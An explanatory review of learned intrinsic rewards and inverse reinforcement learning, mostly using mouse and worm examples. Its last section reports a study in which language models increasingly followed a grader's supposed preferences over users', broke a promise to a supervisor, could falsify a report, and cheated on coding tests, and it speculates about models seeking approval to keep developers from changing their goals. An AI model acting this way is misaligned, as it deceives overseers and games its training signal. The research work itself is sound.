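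Most intrinsic rewards that researchers try on language models are fixed formulas, such as the self-certainty and entropy rewards that *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reviews. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that external checks, such as running code or verifying a proof, are more promising than intrinsic rewards because these checks stay reliable as the model improves. A developer with such a check has less need for a learned reward.

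When language-model training uses meta-gradients, they tend to set something small. *AMFT* (2025) uses one to adjust a single weight, which balances imitating good answers against learning from reward. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to the 2018 method and learns a shaping reward across many kinds of prompt. The reported gains are modest. Answers were 23% more varied, and scores from GPT-4, itself a language model, rose by 4% for honesty and 9% for safety.

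### What the outer loop costs

Computing an exact meta-gradient requires going back through every policy update that the reward influenced. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of updates, and that a simple implementation also has to store the intermediate results of each one. If one update needed a gigabyte of memory, a lifetime of 5,000 updates would need about 5,000 gigabytes. Their method cuts memory use by up to 95% and running time by up to 25%. It helped make DiscoRL possible, but they still describe meta-gradients for networks with billions of parameters as an open question.

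These experiments take a lot of computation. For each of their four small worlds, Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times, with five policy updates in each life before each reward update, or 64 million policy updates per world. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to Gaspard.

To save memory, researchers compute the meta-gradient over only a few policy updates. The 2018 method looks one update ahead and the 2019 method five, although a life can contain thousands. A reward for exploring may seem useless over five updates but prove useful after five hundred. Zheng and colleagues partly made up for this with a second network that estimates how much task reward the rest of the life will bring, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *One Step at a Time* (2021) found that meta-gradients over more updates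 were closer to the right direction on average but varied more from one estimate to the next. Alet and colleagues' search did not use a meta-gradient, because it scored programs by running them. It stopped unpromising programs early but ran the leading ones for a whole life.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, tried to avoid the full calculation. Their agent's intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of events that a designer lists, such as eating and drinking. The method adjusts the weights until this reward would push the policy in the same direction as the task reward. It learned faster than rival methods in five test domains. But the method still looks only one update ahead, and someone has to write the list of events.

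### Rewards that work without explaining themselves

Zheng and colleagues' reward is a network with a memory, so a designer can't read it like a list of event weights. The researchers found out what it rewarded by feeding it different life histories and plotting the output. This showed that it discouraged visits to object B, but not what it would do in situations they hadn't tried. Learned update rules can be hard to interpret too. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) rates neural-network rules as almost impossible to interpret but the best at handling many inputs and long training. Rules proposed by a language model were readable and took little compute to produce, but scaled less well.

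Even if such a network reproduced an animal's innate values perfectly, a biologist might still be unable to describe them. The network would be easier to study than a brain, since a researcher can run it on any input and see the reward it outputs. Alet and colleagues' programs are shorter, but even a program of seven operations can be hard to understand, as they found with their second-best design.

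A learned reward also comes with few guarantees. None of the additive shaping methods that Bahrpeyma classifies both chooses its reward by measured task return and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The two aims are compatible, but an outer loop keeps any reward that raises the return, whether or not its form preserves the best policy. The language-model method with the learned shaping reward adds a penalty that pushes the reward towards the potential-based form, which does preserve it, and the reward ends up close to that form.

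In all of these methods, as in Nguyen and Nguyen's ACWI, the outer loop can't improve the reward function until the agent earns some task reward. Training over many lifetimes eases this problem, because a few lucky agents can provide the experience needed to improve the reward function that later agents inherit. For innate values, the designer still needs a standard for judging a whole life, just as Eureka needs a fitness function.

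The outer loop also passes any fault in its objective on to the learned reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's first bicycle-riding agent earned reward by riding in circles. A reward network trained to increase that reward over many lifetimes would have learned to make new agents start circling sooner.

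## Inferring innate rewards from behaviour

Every living animal already has innate rewards that work well enough to keep it alive. A researcher could try to infer these from its behaviour instead of designing new ones or searching for them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested, among other uses, finding the reward function that an animal or other natural system is maximising. They also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

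### Four explanations of one walk

Suppose the mouse in the three chambers always leaves its nest, goes through the tunnel and eats the grain. With γ at 0.9, an observer might consider four reward functions:

| | Food only | Likes the tunnel | Loves grain | Indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepping from nest to tunnel | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping back from tunnel to nest | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
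| Eating the grain | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Eating the crumb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Return from walking to the grain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Return from eating the crumb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Walking to the grain is an optimal policy under all four reward functions. The last one fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. The second is the first plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.5 for the tunnel and 0 everywhere else. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an observer can't detect it. A mouse that puts up with the tunnel to get to the food takes the same walk as one that likes the tunnel nearly as much as the grain.

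Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit. In their simplest version, the reward depends only on the current state, so the animal gets it whatever it does next. As the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Songhwai Oh derives, the observed action a₁ is then best if it leads to next states that are at least as valuable as those any other action a leads to:

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

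P is the probability of reaching each next state s′, and the values V follow from the reward. Each pairing of a state with an alternative action adds one such inequality, and a constant reward satisfies them all. To choose among the other rewards that fit, Ng and Russell suggested the one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the indifferent mouse, but the rule is a convenience and isn't evidence of what the mouse finds rewarding. If rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin between grain and crumb would come from giving the crumb −1, and the observer would conclude that the mouse strongly dislikes crumbs.

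### What mistakes reveal

If a mouse makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, its mistakes reveal how much better one action is than another, whereas a mouse that never makes a mistake reveals only which action is best. A common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β at 5, the food-only mouse would walk to the tunnel e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, times as often as it ate the crumb. If the grain were worth only 0.8, the ratio would be about 3.

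In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains unknown in such cases, even with unlimited data. *Identifiability* means whether the data single out one reward function. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, two ambiguities remain, including potential-based shaping, so the mouse that likes the tunnel would also make the same mistakes as the food-only mouse. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale is ambiguous too, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choices unchanged.

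The other ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a jump succeeds 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, but so does a reward of 0 for landing and 9 for slipping. An observer can't tell the two apart until the odds change. On a wet day, when half the jumps fail, the first averages 0.5 and the second 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can therefore be almost arbitrarily wrong wherever the odds differ in another. This result doesn't hold for simpler kinds of reward function, in which the reward can't vary with where an action leads.

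These ambiguities are harmless for many engineers. An engineer who wants a robot to copy the mouse's route in the same chambers can use any reward that fits, except the one that makes every route equally good. But a biologist who wants to know whether mice like tunnels has to choose between rewards that predict the same route.

If an agent chose many times between every possible pair of short experiences, and made Boltzmann-type mistakes, its choices would determine the reward for every step that can happen. These noisy choices reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, because how often the agent picks each option shows how close their rewards are. But an experimenter can hardly offer a mouse a choice between one step into a tunnel and nothing, and the result doesn't hold if the mistakes follow another pattern.

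Experimenters can also change the environment, for example by opening a second door that leads directly from the nest to the grain. The food-only mouse would use it, since it would get 1 immediately instead of 0.9, while a mouse that gets 0.45 from entering the tunnel and 0.5 from eating grain would keep using the tunnel. This test distinguishes the two rewards only if grain is worth the same however the mouse reaches it. The shaping formula gives 1 for grain eaten straight from the nest and 0.5 for grain eaten after the tunnel, so a mouse with that reward would also take the new door. Extra environments therefore narrow the candidate rewards most when the observer also limits what the reward can depend on.

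Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that in practice, observers using inverse reinforcement learning can also misread actions that respond to features they have not seen. If a mouse avoids grain because it smells a cat, an observer who doesn't know about the cat will infer that the mouse dislikes grain.

### When the agent's planning is unknown

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the mouse turns rewards into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its *planner* p, a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any policy and any reward function,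 some planner connects the two. The mouse's walk now has explanations like these:

- It wants the grain and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the grain and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this walk whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

Scientists normally reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds a reversal of the reward and a reversal of the planner, which cancel out.

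The third and fourth explanations are among the simplest possible. Any program that contains the planner and the reward can work out the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. These two explanations add almost nothing to that minimum. The true explanation probably adds a lot, because it has to specify where the agent falls short of what it wants, and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct human planner would have to include facts like this.

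Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for the claim that the true explanation is more complex, and their measure of complexity depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is a problem even without that claim, because someone who wanted to help the mouse would not know whether to bring grain or take it away.

Observing the mouse in more environments doesn't help, because a mouse that hates grain and always chooses the worst action by its own values would walk to the grain in any maze. Watching it learn doesn't help either, since a policy can depend on the animal's whole history. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how they reason, which behaviour alone can't supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants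 and when that person is being irrational.

Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour usually assume that the agent is rational apart from random noise. This leads to wrong inferences when the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, someone who puts off going to the dentist every week would appear not to care about their teeth. Other researchers have modelled particular errors, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. For animals, knowledge of the body and recordings from brain circuits can also rule out some models of how the animal plans that behaviour alone can't.

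*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2018 study of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, used knowledge of the body in this way. A moving worm can't turn suddenly, so the model starts with the probability P that inertia alone would take the worm to each next state, and multiplies it by a factor for how valuable that state is:

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) e^(v(s′))

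If inertia alone would make the worm turn 10% of the time, and the reward for turning is 1 higher than for going straight, the worm turns about 23% of the time. An observer who ignored inertia would see it go straight about 77% of the time and conclude that it preferred going straight.

### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Early studies modelled each animal with a single fixed reward function. Such a function can't describe a mouse that looks for water, drinks and then goes home, so later methods let the reward change. Several teams have tested such methods on the same recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Ten mice with restricted access to water explored a labyrinth of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One dead end supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds.

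*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models a mouse's reward as a mixture of maps that changes smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead has the mouse switch abruptly between a few goals, each with its own reward function. The next goal depends only on the current one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes switching depend on location too, since a mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water probably wants something else. It also makes the reward depend on the last few places the mouse has been.

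*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network that summarises the whole path so far and gives a probability to each goal. The method repeats two steps. First, it estimates which goal the mouse was following at each moment. For example, if the network gives water and home 50% each, the mouse might then turn left. If a mouse seeking water would turn left 80% of the time and a mouse heading home 20% of the time, the probability of water rises to 80%. Second, the method refits each goal's reward function to the moments when the mouse was probably following that goal, and retrains the network. After about 140 rounds, it had found one reward function that led to the water, one that led to the entrance and one that spread the mouse around the edges of the labyrinth.

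Nobody knows the true reward of a mouse, so Sheng and colleagues checked how well the model predicted movements on paths that it had not trained on. The last column below converts their scores into the typical probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual next move, out of four possible moves:

| Number of goals | Score | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
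| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

With three goals, the method did better than Ke and colleagues' model, which scored −0.73. The goal also tended to change during visits to the water and the entrance, although Sheng and colleagues had added penalties that discourage rapid switching.

They also tested the method on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. The agent's probability of giving up on its target rose by 15 percentage points each time it hit a barrier. The method tracked this hidden frustration and predicted behaviour better than the other methods. It also recovered the values of the "give up" goal more accurately than they did, with an error of 5.6 against 6.1 for Zhu and colleagues' method. But for the main goal, a model with only one reward function had a smaller error (2.1 against 2.4), so a method that predicts behaviour better doesn't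 necessarily infer rewards more accurately.

This is good evidence that the mice changed goals, because a single reward function predicted their behaviour much worse. It is weaker evidence that they had three goals. The score kept improving as goals were added, up to six, and Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the labyrinth has two obvious destinations and partly to match earlier work. The names of the goals are also interpretations. Zhu and colleagues called a tendency to return to the entrance and stay there "tired", and Sheng and colleagues called the similar pattern "home". A mouse might go there to rest, to feel safe or to be near its cage.

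More importantly, these reward functions assign rewards to locations in one particular labyrinth, and no mouse is born with a reward for the 127th location. The innate reward is presumably something like relief from thirst, and the mouse has learned where to get it. When Sheng and colleagues applied the method to people operating a robot arm by remote control, it found four "intentions": approach, grasp, carry and idle. Nobody has an innate reward for carrying a block. The method finds stretches of behaviour with a common target, but that target may be a step towards something else.

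The labyrinth also suits these methods because it has a limited number of places and moves. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) studied freely moving mice as well, but its method for recovering rewards works only in discrete settings.

### Why two mice behave differently

Yang's model assumes that individuals weigh their needs differently, but animals with the same weights can also behave differently. Suppose a mouse gets a reward equal to its hunger for eating grain, and 0.5 times surprise for entering a new chamber. With hunger at 0.4 and surprise at 1, the new chamber is worth 0.5 and the grain 0.4, so it explores. Its littermate eats the grain instead, for which there are at least three possible reasons:

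- *Weight.* The littermate's weight on surprise is only 0.3, so the chamber is worth 0.3.
- *Bodily state.* The weight is the same, but the littermate's hunger is 0.6, so the grain is worth more.
- *History.* The littermate has seen a similar chamber before, so its surprise is 0.6 and the chamber is worth 0.3.

Only the first is a difference in innate values. To isolate it, an experimenter has to hold the other two constant, and history is harder to control than hunger.

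Several of the studies that Ke and colleagues review illustrate the problem. The worm study found different strategies in fed and unfed worms, which differ in bodily state. Another study found that the rewards inferred for rats changed with training, and so depended on the rats' history. A third found that male and female shearwaters, a kind of seabird, preferred different migration routes. This difference could reflect innate weights, but males and females may also differ in their bodies and in what they have learned about the sea.

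Animals working for the same reward can learn to behave differently. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* describes mice that had to move an object to a target zone to get water. Each mouse found its own solution, which involved passing through a particular waypoint. The researchers suspect that the mice came to value these waypoints in their own right. An observer could easily mistake these learned preferences for innate ones.

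Inherited reward weights may themselves depend on past experience. In Bailey's simulated ecosystem, parents adjust their reward weights in response to experience and pass the new weights on to their offspring. Animals are not known to inherit rewards this way, but if they did, differences present at birth would depend on the lives of earlier generations.

The evidence that innate rewards differ between people is mostly indirect. Some people are born unable to feel pain, so an innate difference can remove a primary reward signal almost entirely. Twin studies commonly attribute around 40% of the variation in personality traits to genetic differences, which makes it likely that innate drives vary among healthy people too, but doesn't show by how much. Genes that influence sociability, for example, could do so by affecting how people plan, how their bodies work or how others treat them, rather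 than by changing innate rewards. Byrnes believes that some people pursue status more than others partly because their innate drives differ in strength. This is plausible, but nobody has a way to infer those strengths from behaviour without first assuming how people plan.

### The drug that people avoid

Behaviour depends directly on what an animal has learned to expect, and only indirectly on its rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug that many people refuse to try because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would produce a high reward if they took the drug, but they decide using their learned value function, which assigns the plan a low value. If the drug would give a reward of 10 and the person expects −20, they never take it, so they never experience the error that would correct their expectation. An observer who assumed that people know their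 own rewards would infer that the drug is unpleasant.

The observer can't learn from the refusal how rewarding the drug itself would be, even if the refusal maximises reward. A defender of the usual methods could argue that it does, because addiction would bring years of misery. This may be true, and then there is no error in the forecast.

People sometimes change their rewards to fit their learned values. Some people with alcohol addiction take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some with opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. An observer who saw only their behaviour after they started the medication would be studying a reward function that the patients had deliberately altered.

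The same gap affects simpler animals. A mouse that was once hurt in a tunnel may avoid tunnels for the rest of its life and never discover that they are safe, so this learned avoidance would look like an innate aversion. Watching an animal's first encounter with something reduces this problem, but the animal may still be applying what it has learned about similar things.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs

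An experimenter can learn more by changing what an agent believes and watching whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with language models. During training, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers, and the score serves as the reward. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as they think the grader rewards what the developers want.

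The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model gave the grader's preferences more weight than the users'.

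In early tests, models told only about the grader's preferences inferred that other people must want the same thing, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please anyone, not just the grader. If the preferences were in the prompt, a capable model might recognise the test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

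They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four authorities and two directions. The fourth authority was European Union law, which they expected to matter least. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

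The clearest results came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

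In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the particular cheats, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

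This is strong evidence that an experiment can separate two motives behind the same behaviour, and that training can change their relative strength. But the increase during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the method took a lot of adjustment and models did not always recall the new beliefs when they were relevant.

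The experiment measured a motive that the models had learned, whereas the reward came from the grader outside them. A similar experiment on an animal would change what the animal expects to find in a chamber but keep its hunger and the food the same. Robinson and Berridge did roughly the reverse. They changed their rats' need for salt but not what the rats had learned about the lever.

Even this intervention can't distinguish between some explanations. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers won't change its other goals. With either motive, each copy would do what it believes the grader prefers. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter could make one copy believe that a low score leads to changes in the model and another believe that it has no consequences.
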